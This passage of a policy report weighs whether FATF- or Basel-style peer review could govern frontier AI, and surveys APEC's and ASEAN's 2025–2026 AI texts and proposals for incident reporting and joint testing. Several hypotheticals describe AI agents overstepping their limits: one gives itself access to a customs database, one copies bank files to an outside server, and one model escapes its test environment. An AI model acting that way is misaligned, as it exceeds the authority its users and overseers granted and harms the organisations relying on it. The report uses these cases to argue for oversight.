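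It also sensibly separates matters of principle from urgent ones. Finance ministers and central bank governors must agree by consensus on the size of the fund and each member's share. Their deputies decide by a two-thirds majority whether to lend, renew a loan or declare a default, according to AMRO, the ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office, which monitors the region's economies for the fund. One hostile government therefore can't block help to a neighbour.

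Yet no member has ever drawn on it. AMRO (2026) confirms that the fund has gone unused since 2010, including during the Covid-19 pandemic, and attributes this to the region's resilience and members' other sources of help, such as their own reserves. AMRO is hardly a neutral judge of this, but it points out that European and Latin American emergency funds offered special credit lines in 2020 and nobody drew on those either. The lack of use doesn't necessarily mean the fund wouldn't work.

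Critics think members may be reluctant to borrow from the Chiang Mai Initiative, an Asian regional fund. A member can borrow only 40% of its limit without an IMF programme. That share began at 20% and rose to 30% in 2014, according to *Swap Lines*, from Yale's New Bagehot Project. Many Asian governments have avoided the IMF since it lent on harsh terms in the crisis of 1997-98, so needing an IMF programme to borrow more makes the fund unattractive. The Asian Century Institute's *Chiang Mai Initiative* also cites complicated procedures and doubts about whether AMRO, the fund's monitoring body, can judge borrowers well enough to replace the IMF. The three largest contributors, China, Japan and South Korea, never meant to borrow from the fund.

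Another weakness is that the $240 billion is only promised. Each central bank keeps its share until a member asks for it, when the lenders may be nervous too. Governments are discussing a fund that members would pay into beforehand and that a special legal entity would hold, according to MacroScan, an economics website. Members also ran yearly practice tests with the IMF from 2016 to 2018, and later tests helped fix gaps in how central banks would transfer the money, according to AMRO's *ASEAN+3 Financial Safety Net More Important Than Ever*.

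Chiang Mai is formally at step 4, but it has never made the decision it was created to make. The fund has had a binding text and majority voting for years, which suggests that these may not be enough to fix a weak forum.

### What separates the cases

| Body | Expert members | Permanent staff | Peer review | Cost imposed by markets | Decision scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FATF | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but its size is disputed | 5 |
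| Basel Committee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some, through investors and foreign supervisors | 4 |
| APEC privacy rules | Yes | Yes, APEC's own | Certifiers check companies; governments don't grade one another | Little for economies that stay out | 3 |
| Chiang Mai | Yes | Yes, at AMRO | AMRO monitors members' economies | None for leaving the fund unused | 4 on paper |

Four cases can't prove much about causes, especially since all concern money or trade. They do suggest that experts and a secretariat aren't enough, since Chiang Mai has both. Unlike the other two, FATF and Basel have officials from some members publicly grade the work of others, and people outside the forum care about the grades.

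Peer review takes a lot of labour. FATF's draft procedures provide for five or six assessors on each team, including a legal, a financial and a law enforcement expert. A country that doesn't supply its share of assessors may have to pay the equivalent cost. The fifth round of reviews, which began in 2024, runs on a six-year cycle, and countries have three years to correct the problems found, according to FATF (2022).

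### Would the same design work for frontier AI?

Several proposals for governing AI are modelled on existing international bodies. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) suggests an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Its inspectors would check whether a government oversees its AI developers properly. Other states could then refuse goods made with AI from uncertified countries and stop selling those countries specialised chips. The proposal borrows from FATF and from the UN agencies for aviation and shipping. *The AI Power Paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) proposes a Geotechnology Stability Board, modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators and works closely with the Basel Committee.

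Certifying countries avoids a serious problem, because no company would have to hand over its model to a foreign inspector. FATF's assessors read laws, interview officials and look at results without examining anyone's bank account. Reviewers of AI policy could check whether a government has an office that receives incident reports, whether it can demand access to a model before release, and whether it has ever done so.

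AI institutes employ people who can test a model, and ten members of the Network could in principle supply assessors to review one another, but APEC's delegations consist mainly of diplomats and trade officials. FATF dealt with a similar shortage of experts by training officials from national agencies, which took money and many years. APEC's secretariat could organise such reviews on a small scale, but the Network might first need an office of its own.

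Deciding what the reviewers should measure is harder. Bank supervisors can argue about how to calculate a capital ratio, but they end up with a number and a minimum. Governments have not agreed on the test score at which a frontier model is too dangerous to release. Reviewers could still grade procedures, but they might then give high marks to a country with excellent reporting procedures even if a developer there was reckless.

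FATF's calendar is also far too slow for AI. Its procedures leave a country about a year between a bad evaluation and a decision on listing, and laws against money laundering rarely become obsolete in that time. AI developers can release several generations of models in a single six-year evaluation cycle. A slow review of institutions might be tolerable alongside a faster channel for incidents, like those for nuclear accidents and computer emergencies. Neither FATF nor Basel offers a model for such a channel.

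The biggest difficulty in applying this model to AI is the lack of market pressure. Banks do more checks when they deal with a country on the Financial Action Task Force's grey list, partly because their own regulators expect it, and these checks give the list its force. No comparable rule makes cloud providers or insurers treat customers differently because the customers' government oversees AI poorly. Governments would have to impose penalties themselves. The obvious one is refusing to sell chips, but the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main multilateral group on exports with military uses, also works by consensus.

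Supporters could reply that FATF also started without a market that responded to its judgments. It began in 1989 and first published a list of deficient countries in 2000, and banks learned to take notice. Investors, or governments buying software, might likewise come to ask routinely about a published assessment of AI oversight. This is possible, and a forum at step 2 or 3 could begin the work without asking for sanctions.

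FATF's founders, however, controlled the financial centres that everyone else needed. The countries they listed were usually smaller and had to adapt. In frontier AI, the United States and China are the countries whose conduct matters most. A bad grade from APEC could embarrass either of them, but no supplier or investor is likely to abandon the American AI industry because of it, and each government could probably find an ally or two to oppose publication.

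Smaller countries also have an alternative to Western-led bodies in AI that they lack in finance. Poorer governments have complained for years about FATF's lists, but no rival body offers them a favorable assessment that international banks would accept. In AI, if a Western-led group gave a poor grade to an ASEAN country that belongs to the Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization, the country might seek a better grade there.

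A FATF for AI would therefore have the most leverage over countries that host large data centres but import the chips. Such a country could lose a great deal if suppliers took a listing seriously, so its government would have a reason to report incidents and let foreign experts review its rules. But most of the models that cause the incidents would still come from companies in the two countries that the list could hardly affect.

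## What has APEC agreed on AI?

Both of those countries belong to APEC. Between November 2025 and November 2026, it adopted five texts that deal with AI or with new technology in general. Their passages on AI contain no government promises to test a frontier model or report an incident. They mention compute more often, nearly always as something to build more of.

### The 2025 initiative

APEC's longest text on AI is the AI Initiative for 2026 to 2030, which the leaders adopted at Gyeongju alongside their declaration. The Initiative (APEC, 2025) sets out three goals: spreading the use of AI, building skills and attracting investment in infrastructure. It then lists twelve "targeted actions", most of which start with a verb like "encourage", "promote" or "share". The leaders also acknowledge that members take different approaches to AI policy, so a government that changes nothing is still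 in line with the Initiative.

In the first action, the leaders encourage "voluntary economy-level AI readiness and impact reviews". These would examine an economy rather than a model, so they would not help anyone find out whether a new model can break into a power company's network. A government might count its data centres, its programmers and the firms that already use AI, and then decide what to improve. The leaders supplied no template or deadline, so different governments' reviews could be hard to compare.

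APEC's own staff and experts had gone further in a 2021 economic policy report. The report, quoted by Turobov and colleagues, called for work with companies on common standards that would require AI systems to pass robustness tests before use. These tests check whether a system still behaves properly when it gets odd or hostile inputs. The leaders left this proposal, which would have been a start on evaluation, out of the Initiative.

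APEC's leaders set a separate goal for compute, covering cloud services, data centres, power stations and grids. The actions under this goal focus on raising money, for instance through partnerships between governments and companies. The leaders did not discuss who may use the chips, how governments might keep track of large data centres, or what a developer should do before a very large training run.

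The Initiative contains nothing on incidents, and the words "safety" and "risk" don't appear in it. The leaders chose the words "secure", "reliable" and "trustworthiness" instead. Safety was not a taboo subject, because APEC's digital ministers had listed it among the risks to mitigate in their statement that year (APEC, 2025).

Two passages are more practical. South Korea announced an Asia-Pacific AI Center, which it will pay for and run itself. The other leaders only "acknowledge" the decision, but the center's tasks include helping to "facilitate information-sharing in the region", which could be useful later. The leaders also scheduled a progress review every year, at a joint meeting of two groups of officials (the Digital Economy Steering Group and the telecommunications working group), and a final review in 2030.

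The Initiative as a whole is a shared statement, which is step 1 of the decision scale. It resembles step 4 because it gives named bodies a yearly reporting date, but officials only have to report what members chose to do, and a member that chose to do nothing does not have to explain why.

### Two statements from Chengdu

Two more texts followed on consecutive days in July 2026, during China's year as host. The first, from the ministers in charge of digital policy, comes closer to incident reporting than any of the other four texts. In it, the ministers acknowledge risks such as data breaches, online scams and the deliberate misuse of AI, and call on members to promote innovation that addresses these risks, including through "the exchange of information and best practices" (APEC, 2026).

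A government that wanted to start an incident-reporting scheme could quote that line, but the ministers named no office to receive the information and no date for sending it. The line also covers only misuse, which means that a person set out to do harm. If an AI agent at a shipping company gives itself access to a customs database because that seemed the quickest way to finish a task, nobody has misused anything, but other users of the same model would still want to hear about it. The ministers used their strongest words, "deep concern", about online scams.

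Xinhua's *APEC ministerial meeting adopts Chengdu Statement on digital technologies, AI* (2026) reports that the chair, China's industry minister Li Lecheng, said the meeting had stressed faster development of communication and computing infrastructure. That goes slightly further than the statement, which doesn't contain the word "computing". The ministers wrote about investment in "digital connectivity and energy infrastructure".

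The second text, APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026), came out of a High-Level Forum on AI the next day. In it, members encourage each other to consider policies that address risks and to share good practice on AI infrastructure. They also encourage support for open-source models (ones that anybody can download and modify) that come with "strong security assurance". The ministers had used the same sentence the day before. Consensus forums normally reuse agreed wording so that officials don't have to negotiate it again. Somebody would have to test a model to give that assurance, but neither group said who would do it or what tests the model would have to pass.

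The firmest promise in APEC's statement is that members "are committed to organizing policy dialogues on AI" when the Digital Economy Steering Group holds its plenary. This is an operational decision because it settles who meets and when. It barely reaches step 3, joint activity, because members promise only discussion, and the topics are innovation, adoption, access and "other emerging issues". The rest of the statement belongs at step 1.

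APEC's *AI Forum Shifts Focus from Breakthroughs to Adoption* (2026) reports that participants wanted greater transparency from AI developers and rules that work across borders, but the statement included neither. Participants also said that the next challenge is no longer to build more powerful models but to turn the technology into real benefits. That is a reasonable priority for most of the 21 members, which don't build frontier models, but it leaves the governance of those models to others.

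### How the word "AI" nearly vanished at Shenzhen

China had bigger plans for the November summit. In May its deputy foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, proposed "a roadmap for innovation-driven growth" for AI and the digital economy (APEC, 2026). By late August AI was on China's list of desired outcomes for the summit, according to APEC's (2026) account of a senior officials' meeting in Dalian.

Three days before the summit closed, China's draft was still clearly about AI. It would promote AI in health care, education and energy, and call for safe and trusted development and action on digital divides, according to APEC's description in EconoTimes' *China’s APEC AI Proposal Puts Safety and Digital Access on Summit Agenda* (2026). On 17 November Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired the senior officials, told reporters that members had reached an important consensus on AI issues and had discussed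 safe deployment, according to CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*.

Two days later, the leaders adopted a companion statement on "digital and emerging technologies" and jobs (APEC, 2026). AI appears in it only in the name of the 2025 Initiative, and "safety" appears once, in a phrase about occupational safety and health. The statement still covers health care, education and energy, so the leaders kept the part of China's proposal about using the technology but not the part about developing it safely.

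The most likely reason is the dispute over "AI" and "SI" that Taiwan's delegation described to reporters. The phrase "digital and emerging technologies" lets each side keep its own term. It is less clear whether some member objected to the safety language itself or whether that language was dropped only because it was attached to the disputed term.

The leaders assigned the companion statement to APEC's working group on human resources development, and senior officials will cover progress on the work in an annual report. This is sensible for retraining programmes, which make up most of the text. It also puts labour and education officials in charge of APEC's newest leaders' statement on technology.

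The summit's main text, the Shenzhen Outlook (listed on APEC's website as the 2026 Leaders' Declaration), adds little on AI (APEC, 2026). In the part on innovation, the leaders "commend APEC's efforts to advance discussions" on emerging technologies, including the AI Initiative. They promise that "we will" support the adoption of these technologies across all sectors and "we will" continue to invest in the infrastructure. But they make no such promise about risks, and only "encourage economies to address potential risks" such as data breaches, online scams and malicious misuse.

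Some news reports made more of this than the wording allows. The Outlook praises past discussions of AI but is not a roadmap for governing it. City News Service's *APEC Leaders Adopt Shenzhen Outlook on Trade Digitalization, Supply Chains, AI* (2026) calls it a four-year roadmap for, among other things, AI governance. The four years probably come from a separate framework on digital trade that runs from 2027 to 2030, and the roadmap that Ma asked for in May was about growth. A Russian report, TASS's *APEC to combat online fraud and AI-enabled crime*, says that APEC members intend to fight the criminal use of AI together, but in the sentence it quotes, the leaders only encourage economies to deal with it. Hosts tend to praise their own summits, and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called the Outlook the most consequential achievement in APEC's history, according to The Standard's *Chinese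 Foreign Minister hails 'Shenzhen Outlook' as milestone as APEC summit concludes* (2026).

The table covers the passages on AI and technology in each text.

| Text | Evaluations | Compute | Incidents | Firmest promise | Decision scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Initiative, November 2025 | Voluntary reviews of economies, not of models | Investment in data centres and power | Nothing | Yearly progress review until 2030 | 1 |
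| Ministers' statement, 23 July 2026 | "Security assurance" for open-source models, with no tester named | Investment in connectivity and energy | Exchange of information on misuse, scams and data breaches | To keep cooperating on data flows | 1 |
| High-Level Forum, 24 July 2026 | The same sentence on open-source models | Good practice on AI infrastructure | Nothing specific | To hold policy dialogues on AI | 1, or 3 for the dialogues |
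| Shenzhen Outlook, 19 November 2026 | Nothing | Continued investment in infrastructure | Economies to address misuse | To support adoption and invest | 1 |
| Companion statement on jobs, November 2026 | Nothing | Digital connectivity only | Nothing | A working group leads and officials report yearly | 1 |

### The case for APEC

Turobov and colleagues, the Cambridge researchers who like APEC's approach, would probably object to the last column. They think a forum gains influence by being the place where different systems meet, and that members can reach the same result with different tools. Their example is bias in AI systems. APEC documents recommend regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tries out a product under a regulator's supervision before the normal rules apply, while G20 documents ask for more varied training data. They also have a good argument about speed. A system that keeps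 learning may behave differently a month after a regulator approved it, so pilots and continuous monitoring could suit AI better than a law that requires one test before release.

*Beyond western paradigms* (2025), an earlier Bennett School of Public Policy article from the same project, calls APEC's method "cooperative implementation". It sorts 72 APEC documents into four periods. At first, officials mostly worried about what AI would do to jobs. Then they came to see it as a source of growth, and from 2021 they discussed rules of their own. In late 2024, according to the article, APEC moved on to "operational implementation".

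"Operational" has a different meaning in the article. The examples include AI that scans shipping containers and Peru's digital programme, so the article describes people using AI rather than governments placing obligations on each other. Customs officers who have learned to use a scanner have benefited from APEC, but that doesn't show their governments could agree on how to respond to a frontier model that had escaped its test environment.

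The Cambridge data also support this. Turobov and colleagues counted how often each theme came up in the documents. "AI risks" is among the 15 most common themes for the African Union and the G20, but not for APEC or ASEAN. The most common themes in APEC's documents are regional cooperation and AI's power to transform the economy. These counts support the claim that APEC is good at getting members to adopt AI, but they give no reason to expect it to make decisions about frontier models.

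Nicolas Miailhe, a specialist in AI policy, spoke in Shanghai in May 2026 to the Pacific Economic Cooperation Council (PECC), an unofficial body of researchers, business people and officials that feeds ideas into APEC. In his slides, *Frontier AI, Cooperation and Shared Prosperity in the Asia-Pacific* (2026), he points out that there is no shared infrastructure for exchanging information on incidents, near misses and new risks in frontier AI. Governments have built such systems for finance, disease outbreaks and climate.

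Miailhe connects frontier AI to APEC's economic work. He argues that cyberattacks and manipulation are economic risks before they are security risks, and that small economies that depend on trade are the most exposed. He adds that freely downloadable models are now only months behind the best closed ones, so dangerous abilities may spread faster than most governments can build defences. Economies without a frontier developer also risk having to accept the prices and standards that developers set. This argument lets an economic forum discuss frontier AI without addressing military matters.

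He hoped that PECC would help prepare for the meetings in Chengdu and Shenzhen, and thought the political space for cooperation was "narrow but real". The results so far suggest that it is very narrow. Two months after his talk, the ministers agreed on their line about exchanging information. Four months later, the leaders adopted a summit text whose passages on technology left out even that line. The companion statement did mention PECC, as one of the bodies that may help with jobs.

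The membership remains the best argument for APEC. Taiwan has a seat under the name Chinese Taipei, which it can't have at the UN, and factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced chips. The United States, China, Japan and South Korea are also members. It is hard to think of another standing forum where officials from all these places meet several times a year. If a serious incident involved a Chinese model running on Taiwanese-made chips in a Malaysian data centre, APEC's officials would at least know how to contact each other.

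### How much the objections weigh

Four objections come up again and again, and they aren't equally strong.

APEC changes host every year, and each new host brings new priorities, so a project that depends on one government's enthusiasm can fade by the next summit. The AI Initiative is less exposed to this because it runs until 2030 whoever is in the chair. City News Service lists the hosts after Vietnam as Mexico, Singapore and Japan, then Chile, Papua New Guinea and Peru. If they keep to that order, Singapore has the chair in 2029 and Japan in 2030, the year of the final review. Both have AI institutes that belong to the Network, so the hosts who know most about testing would take over before the programme ends. The drawback is a three-year wait, during which developers will release several generations of models.

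APEC's small secretariat limits what a scheme could ask of it. Its staff could keep a list of contacts and forward messages, but they could not analyse a technical report on a failed safeguard and would probably struggle to protect a sensitive one from a determined intelligence service. A scheme could avoid this problem by having the work done elsewhere.

American resistance is harder to overcome. In his opening remarks at Shenzhen, President Trump vowed to oppose what he called globalist efforts to regulate AI, according to HeadTopics' *APEC Summit 2026* (2026). An American delegation might well let others exchange voluntary incident reports, since these are not regulation, but it might also see them as the first step towards regulation and object early, when objecting is easiest. Agreement on compute would be harder still. CNA notes that on the Monday of summit week Washington tightened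 its rules to keep Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. The two largest members are in open conflict over who may use the hardware, so it isn't surprising that APEC's texts stick to investment. Trump and Xi also met separately beside the summit, so they don't need APEC to talk to each other.

The agenda is the most serious problem, because it reflects what most members want from APEC. Chinese officials counted nearly 50 economic and trade outcomes from their year as host, according to Global Times' *China, other APEC economies reach nearly 50 economic, trade outcomes* (2026). Twenty-five were digital, covering cooperation platforms, practical projects and the use of AI in trade. Governments send people to APEC who are good at this kind of work. Still, promoting AI adoption is compatible with incident reporting. A health ministry that puts AI into 200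 hospitals will soon have incidents and will want to know what went wrong elsewhere. That may be the easiest argument for incident reporting to make in APEC, where an appeal to catastrophic risk would probably fail.

### What an opt-in scheme would need

If Japan, South Korea and Singapore wanted to start exchanging incident reports in 2027 through an interim pathfinder, the obvious place to propose it would be the Digital Economy Steering Group, where members have already promised to hold dialogues on AI.

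The best ministerial wording for the sponsors to cite is the Chengdu line on exchanging information about misuse. It would be prudent to start with AI-assisted fraud and break-ins, forms of misuse that every member has already condemned. The sponsors could then add agents that exceed their authority, citing the Initiative's aim of "secure and reliable adoption". Starting with these agents would invite an argument about whether APEC has any mandate to address them.

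Next they would need an agreed list of what to report, a short common form, and one office in each economy that sends and receives reports by a set deadline. APEC's secretariat isn't equipped to hold the reports. South Korea's new center is the natural choice, since sharing information is already one of its tasks and South Korea funds it. But governments outside the group, above all China's, might not trust an archive held by an American ally. The sponsors could reduce this worry by requiring the center to pass reports on without keeping company names, or by letting each office send its reports directly to the others.

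In a hypothetical case, a bank in Singapore discovers that its AI agent has been copying files to an outside server without permission. The bank tells Singapore's contact office, which removes the customers' details and sends the form to Seoul. Tokyo receives it the same day, and two Japanese banks that use the same agent switch off the function. The scheme has then served its purpose, although nobody yet knows why the agent copied the files. Only the developer can find that out, and if it is in California, the three Asian governments can ask it to investigate but can't force it to.

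The main weakness of starting small is that the reports would come from users of frontier models, while the most alarming near misses may happen inside developers' laboratories before release. To learn about those, a participating government needs either a law that requires developers to report them or an agreement with the developers, and the American and Chinese governments are best placed to get either.

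The group could grow, though. Six APEC economies also belong to the Network: Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Six is the usual minimum for a full pathfinder, so if the United States stayed out, the group would need another member, perhaps New Zealand or Chinese Taipei. But a group made up only of American partners would resemble the privacy scheme that ended up leaving APEC, and it would lose the forum's one real advantage. The rules should therefore let China join later on the same terms as everyone else, and the first reports should cover problems that China also wants to stop, such as scams.

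Such a scheme would be at step 3. If the participants accepted deadlines, it would reach step 4 for them, and they could even agree to send reports only to members that file their own.

Vietnam took over from China as host at the end of the Shenzhen summit, and nothing in these texts suggests that it wants such a scheme. They mention its host year only once, when the ministers close by saying they look forward to meeting again in Vietnam in 2027. The digital ministers will therefore presumably meet that year, which would give sponsors an occasion to present a working scheme. Vietnam has also signed up to the Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization, so it is clearly willing to discuss AI with other governments, but this could equally draw its attention away from APEC. The three sponsors would need Vietnam to give them half an hour on the agenda, but it wouldn't have to join an interim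 pathfinder itself.

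## What has ASEAN set up for AI safety?

Vietnam already has some practice in chairing talks on AI, having hosted ASEAN's digital ministers in Hanoi in January 2026. Three months earlier, ASEAN's leaders had agreed to create the ASEAN AI Safety Network (AI Safe), a standing body for AI safety, which APEC lacks. The network is separate from the international network of AI institutes, whose only ASEAN member is Singapore.

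### AI Safe on paper

ASEAN's leaders issued the declaration founding the ASEAN AI Safety Network (AI Safe) in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025, citing a shared interest in AI's potential and in reducing its risks (ASEAN, 2025). AI Safe is to share knowledge, coordinate research and help governments develop safeguards, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, an article for civil-society groups. Participation is voluntary, and the declaration is non-binding. Digital Policy Alert's regulatory database entry, *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network*, lists the declaration under "Design and testing standards", but the functions CADE describes don't include testing models.

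Testing wasn't prominent in Malaysia's original proposal either. In January 2025, Malaysia spoke of promoting safety research, responsible adoption and common standards, according to ISIS Malaysia's *As AI use implodes, concerns arise over states’ ability to mitigate risks* (2025).

AI Safe sits near the bottom of a chain of committees headed by ASEAN's digital ministers. Below the ministers, the Digital Senior Officials' Meeting leads on AI, with help from a Working Group on AI Governance that the ministers agreed to set up in ASEAN's *Singapore Declaration* (2024). AI Safe supports both bodies. In ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026), the ministers put the Working Group in charge of "collective safety efforts" and listed AI Safe as a supporting mechanism. An engineer at AI Safe who wanted to run a joint test would therefore probably have to convince the Working Group first and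 then the senior officials.

Malaysia is the host of the ASEAN AI Safety Network. MyDIGITAL, the Malaysian agency whose staff led the feasibility study, describes a permanent secretariat as "envisioned" in *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025). According to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025), a Governing Council of senior officials from the member states would set the network's direction. ASEAN's leaders left the operating rules and funding to the digital ministers and asked Malaysia to bring them a formal proposal.

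The ministers were due to consider that proposal in Hanoi. Their joint statement, published by ASEAN (2026), records a commitment to "operationalise the Network" but doesn't mention the proposal, a budget or staff numbers. Some money could come from the ASEAN Digital Fund, which under its old name supported a dialogue with companies about AI. The World Bank is another possible source, because its 2026 work plan with ASEAN includes collaboration with AI Safe.

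### What happened in 2026

Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said the network's headquarters would open in Kuala Lumpur in early 2026 (The Star, *Asean AI Safety Network regional HQ to be established in KL*, 2025). Kuala Lumpur was still the planned location in January (Free Malaysia Today, *Secretariat for Asean AI Safety Network to be based in KL*, 2026), but the opening was delayed. On 18 July, ASEAN's secretary-general said in Shanghai that AI Safe "will be formally established within this year" (Kao, *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, 2026).

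It is unclear whether AI Safe has met that deadline. Neither the ministers' texts from January nor Kao's speech mentions a test it has run, a report it has published or funding it has received. A delay of some months would be ordinary for an office that needs eleven governments' agreement. Still, Kao called it the world's first regionally endorsed AI safety network before it was formally established.

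Malaysia moved faster at home, where the government announced a Malaysian AI Safety Institute in July. The institute will assess AI systems and do red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The government wants Malaysia to become a regional hub for AI safety, according to the technology site Lowyat.NET in *Govt Launches AI Malaysia Berhad To Lead National AI Strategy, Replacing NAIO*. The institute could lend AI Safe the engineers it needs, but other ASEAN members might then worry that they were paying for a Malaysian laboratory.

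### The guide and the digital trade agreement

ASEAN's first AI document was its 2024 Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, which Kao calls a baseline standard. It gives organisations voluntary advice on matters such as how much human control to keep over an AI system's decisions, and it excludes military uses. In 2025 ASEAN added an expanded guide on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) and a roadmap for governments. All three documents are common guidance, step 2 of the decision scale. A hospital could use them to decide who checks a chatbot's answers, but a government could not use them to find out whether an unreleased model could break into a bank.

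Others can still build on guidance. In November 2026 the ASEAN Banking Council, an industry body, approved the next phase of a project on AI governance in banks. This phase will produce a plan setting out the deliverables, their order and who is responsible for them, in line with the Working Group, according to Daily Tribune's *ASEAN banks map regional AI governance framework* (2026). Banking associations will also hold workshops on sharing fraud information twice a year instead of once. The bankers have come closer to deciding who does what by when than the digital ministers did for AI Safe in Hanoi.

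The Digital Economy Framework Agreement, by contrast, is a legally binding trade agreement. ASEAN's members signed it in Manila on 14 November 2026 after three years of talks. It covers digital trade, data flows, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI, and it enters into force 180 days after signing, according to The Straits Times' *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*. That would be mid-May 2027, so it isn't in force yet.

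A 2025 report by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, raised hopes that the agreement would require common safeguards and shared testbeds, which are controlled settings for trying out AI systems. Official accounts suggest something much looser. ASEAN's *Framework for Negotiating DEFA* (2023), which set the terms for the talks, places AI under "Cooperation on Emerging Topics", which aims to establish mechanisms to help regulators keep up with new technology. Two months before the signing, the Philippine trade official Allan Gepty said that AI agreements in ASEAN typically fall under economic and technical cooperation, such as retraining workers. He added that members would have to negotiate the specific programmes once the agreement took effect, according to SunStar's *Asean regional AI policy eyed amid digital economy pact signing* (2026).

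If members still have to negotiate the programmes, the agreement is unlikely to require them to build testbeds from the start. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, named digital payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents as possible first projects. Testbeds could come later, and a few members could start them without the rest, because the agreement lets countries that are ready go ahead, much as "ASEAN minus X" does. Until such projects start, the agreement's AI provisions belong near the bottom of the decision scale.

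One part of the agreement could even make oversight harder. It covers the protection of source code, the instructions programmers write, according to CNA's *ASEAN countries sign world's first region-wide digital economy pact*. In other trade agreements, such clauses usually stop a government from demanding a company's code as a condition of selling in its market, often with exceptions for regulators. The effect on oversight would depend largely on how broad ASEAN's exceptions are. Testers can learn a lot about a model by giving it tasks without seeing its code, but an investigator who wants to know why an AI agent ignored its limits may need to examine the code.

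### Could a standing body go further than a summit?

ASEAN's leaders also discussed AI at their May 2026 summit, where they welcomed a Philippine proposal for an AI hub for small firms, according to GMA News' *PH pushes AI hub proposal to support MSMEs* (2026). Officials were preparing a declaration on the same subject for November. Leaders can create an office, but they meet for only a day or two and have wars and trade disputes to discuss, so they don't have time to work out why two laboratories got different scores from the same model.

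The ASEAN Regional CERT (computer emergency response team) shows what such an office can do. It connects the government teams that deal with cyberattacks. If hackers use a new trick against a Thai hospital, for example, the Thai team can warn the other countries before the hackers reach them. Every member state and the ASEAN Secretariat have joined its information-sharing platform since May 2025, according to the digital ministers' January statement, and members hold joint exercises. The ministers mention no deadline for sending a warning, so the platform falls somewhere between joint activity (step 3) and a standing procedure (step 4). Leaders' declarations on AI normally stay at step 1.

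The cyber teams had advantages that AI Safe lacks. Governments already employed people for cybersecurity work, while few ASEAN governments have an office that can test an advanced AI model. A government can also examine the damage from an attack on its own network without a foreign company's permission.

AI Safe could still reach step 3 fairly soon, and step 4 for a narrow routine. Members could agree, for example, that every February each government would send native speakers to check a set of test questions, the Singaporean and Malaysian institutes would run the tests in March, and the secretariat would publish the results in June. Everyone would then know what to do and when. Step 5 looks out of reach, because AI Safe could withhold little except the results from a member that didn't take part.

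Technical staff wouldn't remove the veto, because the senior officials on the Governing Council would presumably still decide by consensus. But staff could prepare a proposal so thoroughly that a government would need a real reason to object.

### What the region can add, and what it can't

The best argument for doing this work regionally is language. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tests whether safeguards and filters work in languages other than English, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*. A model might refuse to write a fake bank message in English but write it in Khmer. Developers in the United States and China have less commercial reason to check Khmer than English or Chinese, and Southeast Asian governments have far more people who can judge the answers than testers abroad do.

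When ASEAN's digital ministers met Japan's in January, many stressed the need for AI that reflects their own languages and cultures and worried about relying too much on foreign systems, according to The Nation's *Japan backs ASEAN’s needs-driven AI development initiative*. Japan and Cambodia agreed to cooperate on building a Khmer language model. The people who prepare Khmer texts for training it could also write Khmer test questions.

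Scams are another good reason for ASEAN countries to cooperate on AI safety. Online fraud costs Southeast Asia tens of billions of dollars a year, and fraud networks increasingly use AI, according to The Hanoi Times. The gangs often work in one country and steal from people in another, so a national police force sees only part of the crime. As in APEC, no government is likely to defend scammers.

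Pooling experts would help the poorer members most, because a government that can't afford its own team of evaluators might still be able to send two people to a shared one. A study described in Vietnam Investment Review's *ASEAN unveils digital outlook, AI readiness research* (2026) found that institutional capacity varies widely across the region and that separate national approaches have clear limits.

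However, no ASEAN member builds frontier models or controls access to them. Singapore's open-source SEA-LION, a language model trained on the region's languages, has been downloaded more than 200,000 times but is much less capable than the leading American and Chinese models. AI Safe could pay to use a released model like any other customer, but it couldn't require a developer to provide access before release or with the safeguards switched off, and a developer could ignore results it disliked. The region's market of more than 660 million people could give its governments leverage, but they would have to jointly threaten to restrict a product, and they have just signed an agreement meant to make digital trade easier.

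This objection is nearly decisive for testing before release, when a government could still prevent a dangerous model from spreading. It is much weaker for language tests and scams, where the region has knowledge that developers need. A company that learns its model helps fraudsters in Thai has some reason to fix the problem, if only to avoid bad publicity.

Singapore, which chairs ASEAN in 2027, seems to make a similar distinction, seeking binding rules elsewhere and using ASEAN for practical help. In September 2026 it joined more than 20 countries and the European Union in calling for binding international oversight of frontier models. Its plans for ASEAN are to help small firms, workers and governments use AI, and it will invest in shared language models and governance toolkits for the region, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore to push wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data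 flows*.

### The African Union's version

The African Union also prefers consensus, although its founding treaty allows a two-thirds vote if consensus fails. Its ministers endorsed a Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. Like ASEAN's guide, the strategy has no legal force, and each government decides how much of it to carry out. Turobov and colleagues found that African Union documents discuss the risks of AI more often than ASEAN's do, so the African Union may have more trouble paying for the work than agreeing that it matters.

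The African Union has 55 members, five times as many as ASEAN, and far less computing capacity. Kenya is the only African country in the international network of AI institutes, and Singapore is the only ASEAN member. But Singapore is much richer than Kenya, and its wealthy neighbour Malaysia wants to host a regional office. An African equivalent of AI Safe would probably depend more on foreign donors, who might want to influence what it tests. The argument from language is even stronger in Africa, where people speak well over a thousand languages, and Kenyan testers wouldn't need a developer's approval to try a released model in Swahili.

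## Can governments test frontier models together without binding rules?

Kenyan and Singaporean testers have worked together on testing in Swahili because both countries belong to the international network of AI institutes, though no law required them to. The Network has completed three joint tests since 2024 and published its first guidance in July 2026, which is more practical work on evaluation than APEC or ASEAN has done. But the tests are now old, and the Network itself cannot obtain a new model before the developer releases it.

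### How the Network began

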